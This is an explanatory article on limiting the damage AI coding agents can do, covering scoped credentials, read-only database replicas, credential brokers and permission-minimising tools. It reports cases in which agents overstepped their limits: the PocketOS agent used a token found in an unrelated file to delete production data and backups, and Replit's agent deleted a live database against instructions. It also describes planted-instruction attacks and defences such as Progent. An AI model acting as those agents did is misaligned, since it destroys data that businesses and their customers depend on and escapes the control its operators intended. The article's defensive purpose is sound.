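# Making an AI agent's worst mistake recoverable: scoped credentials, read-only replicas, separate environments and feature flags

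## What makes an agent's mistake recoverable

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to carry out a task set by a person. Agents now write and release code, run commands on databases, and create and remove cloud servers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool use in the customer traffic it examined. During ordinary work, a few agents have taken only seconds to delete data that a business depended on.

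Developers can try to make agents err less often, and they can also arrange the surrounding systems so that people can repair the damage when an agent does err. The second approach relies on techniques that are mostly older than AI agents: keys that permit only a few actions, read-only copies of a database, separate systems for testing, switches that turn new code off, and delayed deletions. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and, until testing methods mature, to prioritise resilience and reversibility over efficiency gains.

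Long tasks make it hard to rely on a low error rate alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all N steps right is 0.99 to the power N, which falls below one half at 69 steps. Real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, and one mistake often leads to another, so the true chance can be well above or below this. Still, someone who gives an agent hundreds of steps should expect some to be wrong.

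### From a request to a changed row

Suppose a shop chain's website shows the wrong opening time for its Leeds branch, and a developer asks a coding agent to change it to nine. The model has no direct connection to the database, so it writes text that names a tool and supplies the details. An ordinary program around the model, called the client, turns that text into a tool call, which is a request to other software.

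Many clients and tools exchange these requests in a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as an open standard that would spare developers from writing a new connector for every data source. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes the exchange. The client requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model selects a tool, and the client sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server. The server carries out the operation, and the client passes the result back to the model, which selects the next step.

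One of the specification's example tools, `execute_sql`, accepts a database command as free text. To set the Leeds branch's opening time to 09:00, the model might write `UPDATE branches SET opens = '09:00' WHERE id = 14`. If it omits the `WHERE` clause, the same tool changes the opening time of every branch. If it writes `DROP TABLE branches`, the same tool deletes the whole table.

The harm a mistaken command can do depends on which database receives it and which credential the server presents. Production is the live system, with the data that real users depend on. Development and staging are copies where people build changes and practice releasing them. The credential is the key, token, password or role that the server presents to the database. The database checks whether the credential permits the command and either executes or refuses it, with no information about who wrote the command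 or why.

A record such as an opening time is data inside a database. The company created the database itself, with its disks and often its backups, through a separate set of commands called the control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* gives launching a virtual server as an example of a control-plane action, and assigns ordinary use, such as reading from or writing to a disk, to the data plane. Control-plane mistakes can be much harder to repair because they can remove the whole database, sometimes along with the backups needed to rebuild it, whereas a bad command inside the database damages rows or tables.

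Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one action or one credential can damage. *What is the “Goldilocks” number of cloud-computing accounts*, from the communications software company Twilio, explains it as how far the damage would extend if there were an explosion in the infrastructure. The cause may be an attacker or a company's own software, which includes an agent that misreads its task.

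### Restored, offset, or permanent

Even if the faulty command reached every branch, the company's staff can restore the old opening times exactly, provided they have a good copy of the table. Two measures of such a repair are its recovery point and its recovery time. The recovery point is the moment to which the restore returns the data. If the last backup ran at midnight and the accident happened at three in the afternoon, fifteen hours of changes are missing. The recovery time is how long the restore takes. Organisations usually set targets for both in advance. NIST's *RPO*, an entry in the American standards agency's glossary, defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which an organisation must recover data after an outage. Ohio State University quotes the agency's matching definition for recovery time, the overall length of time that a system's components can spend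 in recovery. The actual results depend on which copy survived and how long the restore took, so they may miss the targets.

Restoring the data also leaves the cause of the mistake in place. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judge whether returning the agent's own state to the moment before its first error would have been enough to recover. Claude judged that it would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it placed the fault in the plan, the brief or a rule for stopping, so a restart would have repeated it. Almost none of the runs touched a shared system, so they provide little evidence about damaged databases, but they suggest that it is risky to restore the data and let the same agent carry on.

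*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action compensable if it can't be exactly reversed but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. The paper relates this idea to the saga, a pattern that database researchers described in 1987, in which each step of a long job has a second step that offsets it. A refund is a common example. The customer gets the money back, but the bank statement shows both payments, and the customer went without the money for a few days. Wang and colleagues point out that compensation can also fail. For example, the refund may go to a card that the customer has since closed.

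Other mistakes cannot be undone, such as sending a message that the recipient has since read. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by reversibility, does not accept a restored local copy as proof that a disclosure has been undone. The harm may also fall on someone with no connection to the agent. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that payments, messages and similar effects often cannot be literally undone because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it coded provide any rollback mechanism.

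Anthropic's study gives a rough estimate of how common such actions are. Of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The typical example was an email to a customer. Claude judged each call separately, with little information about the systems behind it. This is a serious limit, because how much harm a deletion does depends on whether the company has a recent backup.

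### How often agents do damage

Halamish and Tokarev's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026) is the largest count so far of AI harm in companies. They searched incident databases, the security press and practitioners' forums, and collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Claude cleaned and grouped the records, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases that concerned businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

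Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells security products and gains if its customers worry. Their report, *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026), opens a series of articles tied to the launch of a Cyera product aimed at this problem. A larger difficulty, whoever does the counting, is that public reports give no failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident in the same months. The reports also favour dramatic accidents, as the researchers acknowledge, and firms have good reason to keep quiet about mistakes they repaired quickly. The researchers found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they attribute to the greater freedom companies gave their agents. Growth in the number of users, or of journalists interested in the subject, would produce the same rise.

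The count shows that an agent with legitimate access and an ordinary task can do serious damage without an attacker's help, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely that is on a given day.

### Bookkeeping for the worst action

Without a failure rate, an expected loss is mostly guesswork. The worst loss that a single action could cause is easier to work out, since it depends on permissions and backups that a company can inspect. The following formula is this text's own, a way of keeping accounts and not an established measure:

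W(K) = max over every action a that K allows of [D(a) + c·T(a) + X(a)]

K is the set of credentials the agent can reach. The cost of the agent's worst mistake, W(K), is the largest value of D(a) + cT(a) + X(a) among all actions a that those credentials allow. D(a) is the value of the data permanently lost, T(a) is the length of the outage in hours, c is the cost of an hour of outage, and X(a) is the cost of effects on outsiders, including any attempt to compensate them. If staff can restore everything exactly and no outsiders are affected, the only cost is the outage.

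In an invented example, an agent can run any command on a shop's table of orders, and the worst command deletes the table. The newest backup is two hours old, and the orders missing from it are worth £4,000. The restore takes five hours at £2,000 an hour, and late deliveries cost customers £3,000, so W(K) is £17,000. If the agent is also given a control-plane key that can delete the database and its backups in one call, D rises from £4,000 to the value of every order the shop has ever recorded, perhaps £900,000, although the agent is no more likely to err than before.

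The formula covers only one action, but small actions add up. One case in Halamish and Tokarev's collection is a loop that made 2.3 million calls to an outside service over a weekend. X is also hard to quantify, since no figure adequately measures the harm a leaked medical record does to the patient.

The set K needs the most care, because it has to include the credentials an agent could find as well as those it was given. A coding agent reads files as part of its work, including files where developers have left passwords and keys for other purposes. Once the agent has read a key, the system that key opens will accept it just as it would from its owner. If a credential in K can open a store of secrets or issue new keys, those secrets and keys belong in K too. The agent that destroyed the data of PocketOS, a supplier of car-rental software, was supposed to be working in a staging environment,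 but turned to the live infrastructure after it ran into a credential problem. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, summarised the joint guidance of May 2026 as advising organisations not to grant agents broad or unrestricted access. That is sound advice for keys that people grant on purpose, but it doesn't address keys left in old configuration files.

### Why an instruction does not lower the maximum

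Suppose the developer adds "never touch production" to the agent's instructions. The agent will probably comply most of the time, but W(K) stays the same because K is unchanged and the systems behind it accept the same commands. The instruction changes how likely the agent is to choose a bad action, and W(K) doesn't depend on likelihood. If the database rejects the command, however, that action is no longer possible, whatever the model produces. Instructions are still useful, since they take almost no effort to write and may well prevent many accidents, but they are a poor safeguard against an accident that a company could not survive. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it in plain words to leave production alone.

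Labels on tools have the same weakness, because a tool labeled read-only can still write if its credential permits writing. The Model Context Protocol lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but a Model Context Protocol (2026) post explains that these marks are hints, which clients must distrust unless they trust the server. The specification requires servers to implement access controls, but only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations.

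Fixed rules can block a harmful call before it takes effect only if every call passes through the check and the rules cover the harm in question, according to Wang and colleagues' comparison of families of controls. A filter that stops `DROP TABLE` in one tool achieves little if the agent can also open a command line and connect to the database from there.

Requiring a person to approve each call limits an agent only while that person keeps the requirement on and reads the requests. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were watching.

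Watching an agent helps when it spends half an hour going in the wrong direction, but is of little use against a single command. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an even faster deletion. Halamish and Tokarev observe that an agent can finish a destructive action in the time an alert takes to fire. By the time anyone reads the alert, the database has either rejected the command or executed it. If it executed the command, staff can restore data only from copies the agent couldn't reach.

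## Scoped credentials: limiting what an agent can call

A credential's scope defines which actions it permits, on which resources, and for how long. If the only credential an agent can reach doesn't permit deletion, deleting the database no longer counts towards W(K), however badly the agent misreads its task.

### How a service checks a request

Suppose the shop chain keeps photographs of its branches in cloud storage, and an agent asks the storage service to replace the photograph of the Leeds branch. The service first establishes whose credential came with the request. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls the holder a principal, which may be a person, a program or a role. The service then looks for a rule that lets this principal perform the requested action (replacing a file) on the requested resource (the Leeds photograph).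 A rule may include conditions, such as requiring the request to come from the company's own network. If a rule permits the request and no rule forbids it, the service replaces the photograph. Otherwise it returns an error.

The same tutorial set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) reproduces the passage. The tutorial's main argument for the principle is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", and improper use comes second. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking mostly of honest mistakes, though security manuals now tend to present least privilege as a defence against intruders.

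Specifying what an agent's job requires is harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a developer has to set limits: the tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the details the model fills in, the amount of data that comes back, and the authority that one agent hands to another. In the Leeds example, the agent needs a tool that replaces files, but only at one step and for one file name. It doesn't need a list of everything else in the store, and a second agent that only resizes the picture doesn't need access to the store.

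*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common frameworks for building agents, found that they let a developer choose which tools the model can see but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorised. An agent with a tool for replacing files can then replace any file its credential allows, because only the storage service checks the call.

### Combining policies on AWS

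On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, several policies can apply to a single request. An identity policy lists what a user or role may do. An administrator can also set a permissions boundary, which limits that user or role's permissions but grants none itself. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the resulting permissions as the intersection of the two policies. A program can also send a session policy when it requests a temporary session under a role. AWS then gives the session only what both the role's identity policy and the session policy allow. An explicit denial in any of these policies overrides every permission.

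Let I, B and S be the sets of requests that the identity policy, the boundary and the session policy allow, and let N be the set of requests that any policy explicitly denies. The session can make the requests in

(I ∩ B ∩ S) − N

Suppose the shop chain's operations staff have a role whose identity policy allows all actions on file storage and databases, but explicitly denies any change to the store that holds the backups. The security team has put a boundary over the role that allows only file storage. A developer starts a session for the photograph agent with a session policy that allows reading and writing files.

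| Request | Identity policy | Boundary | Session policy | Explicit denial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a photograph | allows | allows | allows | none | executed |
| Delete a photograph | allows | allows | no mention | none | refused |
| Delete a database | allows | no mention | no mention | none | refused |
| Overwrite a backup | allows | allows | allows | yes | refused |

This arrangement suits agents because a developer can start a different session for every task without asking an administrator to rewrite the role. If the developer makes a mistake in the session policy, the session still can't exceed the permissions allowed by the role and its boundary.

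Explicitly denying an action is safer than leaving it out of the agent's permissions. On AWS, a resource such as a file store can have its own policy, and AWS warns that, for some kinds of principal, a permission in that policy can succeed even if the identity policy, boundary or session policy doesn't mention the action. If the photograph store's policy grants deletion directly to the agent's session, the agent can delete photographs. It still can't overwrite the backups, because that action is explicitly denied. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* gives the example of a user, Carlos Salazar, who tries to save a file in a store for logs. AWS checks for denials before it considers any permissions, finds one and refuses the request.

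### The PocketOS deletion

The car-rental software supplier PocketOS hosted its systems with the cloud company Railway, whose tokens offered far less choice. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the database disappeared on a Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates this to 24 April 2026, though some press reports imply the 25th, the day Crane published his account.

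The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. To do that, it used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web addresses. The agent used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a volume. Railway's interface accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups attached to the volume, although Railway later recovered the data from copies it kept elsewhere.

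Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, and it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Daily WTF, a site that collects programming disasters, objects that such an answer is no confession, because a model asked to explain itself generates whatever is plausible given the conversation so far. That objection is fair and a good reason not to base an account of the accident on the agent's answer, but the token's role is clear without it.

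Crane and Railway describe the token differently. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of the token's reach, that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning that it carries an administrator's full powers. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and a suitable narrower scope existed. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced more access than the work needed. Railway's *Public API* documentation sets out the four levels of access:

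| Access | What it reaches | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | all of a user's resources and workspaces | personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace token | one workspace | a team's shared automation |
| Project token | one environment in one project | releasing software |
| OAuth, a standard for delegated access | whatever the user grants | outside applications acting for the user |

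While creating a project token, The Daily WTF's writer found no way to limit it to particular actions, so it can do anything within its one environment. Crane was right that tokens couldn't be limited to specific operations but wrong to say the same of environments. If the file had held a project token for staging, Railway would have refused to delete a production volume. But PocketOS wanted the token for managing web addresses. If those addresses belonged to the live service, the job required a production token, which could also have deleted the production volume.

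Other hosts do limit tokens by operation. DigitalOcean (2024) introduced tokens that permit only chosen actions, such as creating a server or updating a firewall. Its earlier tokens gave either read-only or read-and-write access to everything a team owned. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread on Railway's own forum, a user worried about production asks for a read-only token to give an agent. The pinned answer is that Railway has none. It suggests instructing the agent to ask permission before doing anything destructive, but PocketOS also had instructions against destructive commands.

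Crane also wants services to require confirmation before any destructive command, using a step an agent can't complete, such as entering a code sent by email. The Daily WTF is sceptical, since most cloud providers don't require this and treat a valid credential as proof of intent. Abdelwahab explains that automatic release scripts depend on being able to run a command with only a token. A compulsory email would interrupt all of them. Confirmation therefore works best for a few rare commands, and somebody still has to decide which tokens can call the rest.

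### The Cost Explorer outage

A credential can be too broad even when nobody has misplaced it. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, went down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the *Financial Times*' account, which is based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and it chose to delete an environment and recreate it.

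Amazon blames the outage on a misconfigured role. In its statement, the company called this a user's error, not the AI's, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

The two accounts disagree about the agent's choice but largely agree about the permissions. According to the *Financial Times*, Amazon treated the tool as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same access, and the engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Amazon says the engineer's own access was too broad. On both accounts, the credential let whoever used it, engineer or agent, destroy more than Amazon had intended in a single step. If Amazon is right that any tool could have caused the outage,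 the case for narrowing the role is stronger, because a better agent would not have removed the danger.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production. Review should catch some bad plans, but it doesn't by itself reduce the role's permissions once the reviewer has agreed.

### Tokens that expire and keys the agent never holds

Abdelwahab describes the token at PocketOS as long-lived, so it still worked when the agent found it. Services can instead issue tokens that expire, as AWS does for temporary sessions and Railway does for OAuth access tokens, which last an hour. If the token for web addresses had also lasted an hour, it would most likely have expired before the agent found it.

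Expiry protects against later reuse of a forgotten or stolen token, but it doesn't restrict what the token can do while it is valid. A 15-minute token lasts 100 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. Programs that run for hours also need a way to renew their tokens, and if the agent can reach the renewal credential, that credential belongs in K as well.

A credential broker keeps the user's credential away from the agent altogether. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built one for agents that use services such as email and calendars. The agent starts with no permissions. It submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and the broker works out which permissions the plan needs and asks the user to grant any that are missing. The agent then receives a session token that refers to those permissions. The broker intercepts each call and checks it against them. If the call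 is permitted, the broker attaches the user's real credential and forwards the call to the service. Otherwise, it returns an error and the service never receives the request. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, gives the reason for such designs: an agent can't misuse a credential that is absent from its context, whatever it concludes about the task.

A broker protects a key only if the key isn't stored anywhere else. Railway now offers something similar in its remote MCP server, where the user logs in through a browser and selects the workspaces and projects the agent may manage. The tokens are short-lived and are never written to disk. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot go rogue because the server has a fixed set of tools is too strong. A coding agent with a command line can still send its own web request with any other token it finds on the machine, as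 happened at PocketOS, and a fixed set of tools is only as safe as its most destructive tool. Anyone who installs a broker must also search for old keys and revoke them, not just delete them from the file.

Keeping many keys in one place also creates a target. In October 2026 an intruder in Railway's systems obtained and decrypted customers' variables, the settings where developers commonly store passwords and keys. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of workspaces affected at about 100,000 at most, or 1.85 per cent. Railway's variable store wasn't a broker for agents, but a broker's store of keys would be just as attractive to an intruder. A broker is probably still worth using for a company whose main worry is its own agent's mistakes, if the keys in the broker have narrow scopes too.

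### How agents come to hold too much access

The simplest cause of an overly broad credential is that the service offers nothing narrower. Railway's tokens are one example, and connection strings from the database host Prisma are another. A connection string is the line of text a program uses to log in, and Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, warns Prisma's customers that anyone who has one can read and write the whole database. Prisma can't restrict these credentials to certain tables or make them read-only, although many databases have roles that do both.

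Agents also inherit the access of the people they work for, as Kiro did. A person may need broad access over a year of varied work, while a single task needs very little of it. Restricting the person's access doesn't always restrict the agent's. Railway administrators can hide projects from workspace members by sorting the members into access groups, but according to Railway's documentation, this doesn't change what a workspace token can reach. A company could restrict all its staff this way, and an agent with a workspace token could still see every project.

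Scoping is also difficult because nobody knows the agent's needs in advance. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* points out that the same agent may reconcile two ledgers in the morning and triage alerts at night, using different systems for each task. Companies often review an employee's permissions every quarter, which is far too slow for this, so Cloudflare argues for granting access per task and withdrawing it when the task ends. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its observation about changing tasks holds regardless. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) cites the Model Context Protocol's similar recommendation that a client start with a minimal scope and request more when it needs it.

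When a token's scope is too narrow for a request, the quickest fix is a token with broader access. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a thread on Railway's forum, jjao's requests were rejected until they switched from a workspace token to an account token, as a reply advised. In veveeavatar's *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config*, the user's AI agent had similar trouble, and the answer was that a project token can't run certain commands, which require an account or workspace token. Both replies were correct, but a user who follows such advice now has a token that reaches a whole workspace or account, and nothing prompts them to replace it once the job is done.

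The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, collected 445 survey responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. The resulting report, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), reports that 53 per cent of organisations had seen AI agents exceed their intended permissions, and that only 8 per cent of respondents said this never happened. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

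The word "intended" matters in that result because a service that checks credentials properly doesn't let an agent exceed the permissions it has. In many of these cases, the organisation may have granted more than it meant to. The survey results don't show whether an agent read one folder too many or deleted a database. Zenity's chief executive describes violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, but that figure seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never", including people who may not have known. The survey does support the conclusion that many security staff believe the access their agents use differs from the access they meant to give.

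### Choosing the limits automatically

If people can't foresee what each task needs, software might work it out as the task proceeds. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checking program between an agent and its tools. The program checks each call against a policy, a list of rules about tool names and call details, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

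In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack, then narrows the Slack rule to one recipient once the agent has looked up the user's name there. If the agent tries to follow an instruction planted in another email to forward the inbox to a stranger, the program blocks the call because no rule permits sending email.

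A model that writes policies can be wrong or deceived, so Progent doesn't let it widen them without the user's approval. When the model proposes a new policy, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether the current policy already allows every call that the new one would. If it does, Progent adopts the new policy automatically. Otherwise, the user decides whether to approve the change, either case by case or through a rule set in advance.

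Shi and colleagues tested this on two collections of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB. On both, agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. These runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and assumed a careless user who approves every expansion. When the first policy was frozen for the whole task, 2.5 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and none did when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Only 6 per cent of policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to read.

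These experiments measure resistance to attackers, so their results may not carry over to an agent's own mistakes. A planted instruction usually calls for something far from the task, which a policy can easily exclude. A mistaken agent may attempt something close to the task, and the model that writes the policy may misread the request in the same way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when they write them by hand. Users can also install Progent as a proxy without changing the agent, but calls to the agent's built-in tools bypass the proxy, and a coding agent's command line is often one of those tools. To cover them, a developer has to add Progent to the agent's own code.

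MiniScope leaves the choice of permissions to arithmetic. It starts from the scopes that services such as Gmail already define, each of which permits a set of methods, the individual operations a program can request. Several scopes often permit the same method. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 methods, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total. MiniScope instead solves

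minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the user grants scope v and 0 otherwise, and at least one granted scope must permit each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same calculation on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods but needed only 32. The extra access included changing and deleting emails, although ChatGPT's interface described the connector as read-only. Users who approved it had no reason to suspect that they were allowing it to delete their emails.

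The researchers also asked five language models to choose the permissions. On average, the models' choices permitted up to 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's, with the worst results on tasks that spanned several applications. GPT-5 did best, at 1.12 times on those tasks, but consulting it added about $0.063 to each request. MiniScope itself added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. The larger burden is on the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18 and 60 per cent of requests led to a confirmation prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user who presses "Always allow" to stop the prompts makes a permanent grant. The requests were synthetic, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents finished their tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge these systems by the attacks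 they stop, their wrongful refusals and the burden they place on users, and neither experiment covers all three.

Counting methods is also a doubtful way to decide which grant is smallest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* examines scopes that overlap without either containing the other, so that a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose an agent needs to read calendar events and two scopes allow it. One also permits ten other kinds of reading, and the other also permits deleting events. By MiniScope's count, the scope with deletion is smaller, because it permits two methods and the other permits eleven. A company that wants to limit its worst loss should choose the read-only scope. Zhu and colleagues let developers replace the count with another measure, and a better measure for this purpose would be the damage that each scope's worst method could do.

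Even a well-chosen scope permits some mistakes. MiniScope doesn't stop a wrong call within a permission the user has granted. For example, an agent asked to delete one old email needs permission to delete emails, and Gmail's scopes don't limit that permission to particular emails, so the agent could delete the wrong one.

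## Read-only replicas: data an agent can query but not change

Many tasks only require an agent to read data, such as working out which branches sold the most kettles in October or why an invoice shows the wrong total. For these tasks, a company can connect the agent to a replica. This is a second database server that continually copies the primary, the live server that accepts writes. The replica answers queries but refuses changes, so an agent that misreads its task and tries to delete the orders table gets an error message.

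### How a replica follows the primary

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, keeps an ordered record of changes called the write-ahead log. It records each change there before it writes the changed table to disk, so that it can rebuild the tables after a crash. A replica uses the same log. Suppose someone changes the Leeds branch's opening time on the primary:

1. The primary adds the change to its log, followed by a commit record, which marks the change as final.
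2. A program on the primary sends the new log records over the network to a program on the replica.
3. The replica writes the records to its own disk.
4. Another program on the replica replays them, which makes the same change to the replica's copy of the table.
5. Once the replica has replayed the commit record, new queries there return the new opening time.

interdb.jp's *How to Conduct Streaming Replication* traces this sequence for a setup in which the primary waits for the replica to confirm that it has the records. By default the primary doesn't wait. PostgreSQL's *Log-Shipping Standby Servers* puts the usual delay at under one second if the replica can keep up with the load. The manual also says that records leave the primary only after the change is final, but Albe (2025), in *Inaccurate statement about log shipping replication mode*, points out that they can leave earlier. Queries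 on the replica still don't see the change until the commit record arrives.

The replica copies mistakes too. If someone deletes a table on the primary, the replica usually loses it about a second later, unless administrators have set the replica to stay hours behind.

To see why a replica can't accept changes of its own, it helps to know how PostgreSQL stores them. A transaction is a group of commands that take effect together or not at all. When a transaction changes a row on the primary, PostgreSQL gives the transaction an ID and marks the new version of the row with it. According to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*, transactions on a replica never receive an ID and can't write to the write-ahead log. The replica therefore refuses these commands, among others:

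| Purpose | Refused commands |
|---|---|
| Change rows | `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `MERGE`, `TRUNCATE` |
| Change the structure of the database | `CREATE`, `ALTER`, `DROP` |
| Change permissions | `GRANT`, `REVOKE` |
| Maintain tables | `VACUUM`, `ANALYZE`, `REINDEX` |
| Lock rows or take the next number in a sequence | `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, `nextval()` |
| Leave read-only mode | `SET TRANSACTION READ WRITE` |

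An agent can still run ordinary `SELECT` queries and export the results. It can't create even a temporary table, so it has to fit a long analysis into one query or do the intermediate work outside the database.

### Five ways to make access read-only

Products use the phrase "read-only" for arrangements of very different strength. This table starts with the weakest.

| Where the limit sits | What stops a write | Who can change or misjudge it |
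|---|---|---|
| Prompt or tool label | the model's choice, or a client that acts on the label | the model, or whoever wrote the label |
| Filter in the connector | a program that inspects each command | developers who fail to foresee some way of writing |
| Session setting | the database, while the setting is on | anyone who uses the session, including the agent |
| Role without write permission | the database's check of the role | an administrator who grants too much |
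| Replica | the server, which can't write | someone who promotes the replica or connects the agent to the primary |

Wrongly labelling a tool as read-only can be worse than leaving it unlabelled. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should assume that an unlabelled tool can write and destroy data, but they may skip the confirmation dialog for a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only. Model Context Protocol reports that many servers have no labels and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious assumption.

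An administrator can enforce read-only labels with a policy from Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use*, which makes Google's systems refuse any call to a tool without such a label. The model can't override that refusal, but the policy depends on the labels being correct. It also can't be used for other companies' servers, according to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*.

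A connector is the program, often an MCP server, that passes an agent's commands to the database. Some connectors check the text of each command and reject anything that looks like a write. In 2025 and 2026, some connectors advertised as read-only had flaws that let writes through. AWS Labs, which publishes such a connector for PostgreSQL, warns that "a blocklist cannot enumerate every dangerous construct" and that nobody should rely on one alone.

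A filter probably catches many honest mistakes, because the agent isn't trying to get past it. The connector from PlanetScale, a database host, blocks any `UPDATE` or `DELETE` that lacks a `WHERE` clause. This rule would have stopped the command that changed every branch's opening time, but it wouldn't stop one whose `WHERE` clause matches too many branches. For commands such as `DROP`, the connector prompts the model to ask a person for confirmation, so a whole table can be lost if the model doesn't ask.

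With session settings, the database itself does the check. AWS's *Oracle read-only tables and partitions and PostgreSQL Aurora replicas* describes a setting that makes transactions in a database read-only by default, so attempts to write produce an error. On a primary, though, a session whose role can write can also turn writing back on. An agent might do this if it treats the error as a fault to fix, much as the PocketOS agent looked for another token when its credential didn't match.

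If the role itself lacks write permission, the database rejects writes even if the agent changes the session setting. In two security bulletins about its PostgreSQL connector, *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) and *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), AWS advises users to upgrade and calls a dedicated role with minimal permissions the strongest control. To read data, the role needs permission only to connect, to use the relevant schemas (named groups of tables) and to run `SELECT` on their tables. AWS also advises forcing the role's transactions to be read-only and never connecting the agent as a superuser, an administrator role that can bypass most of the database's checks.

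Such a role also blocks writes through routes that the connector's developers didn't anticipate. According to pREST's *Read-only PostgreSQL for AI*, pREST, a program that gives software web access to PostgreSQL, offers agents only read-only tools, but its ordinary web interface on the same server may still accept writes. A read-only role blocks writes through both. However, an administrator can add a permission to the role for an urgent job and forget to remove it.

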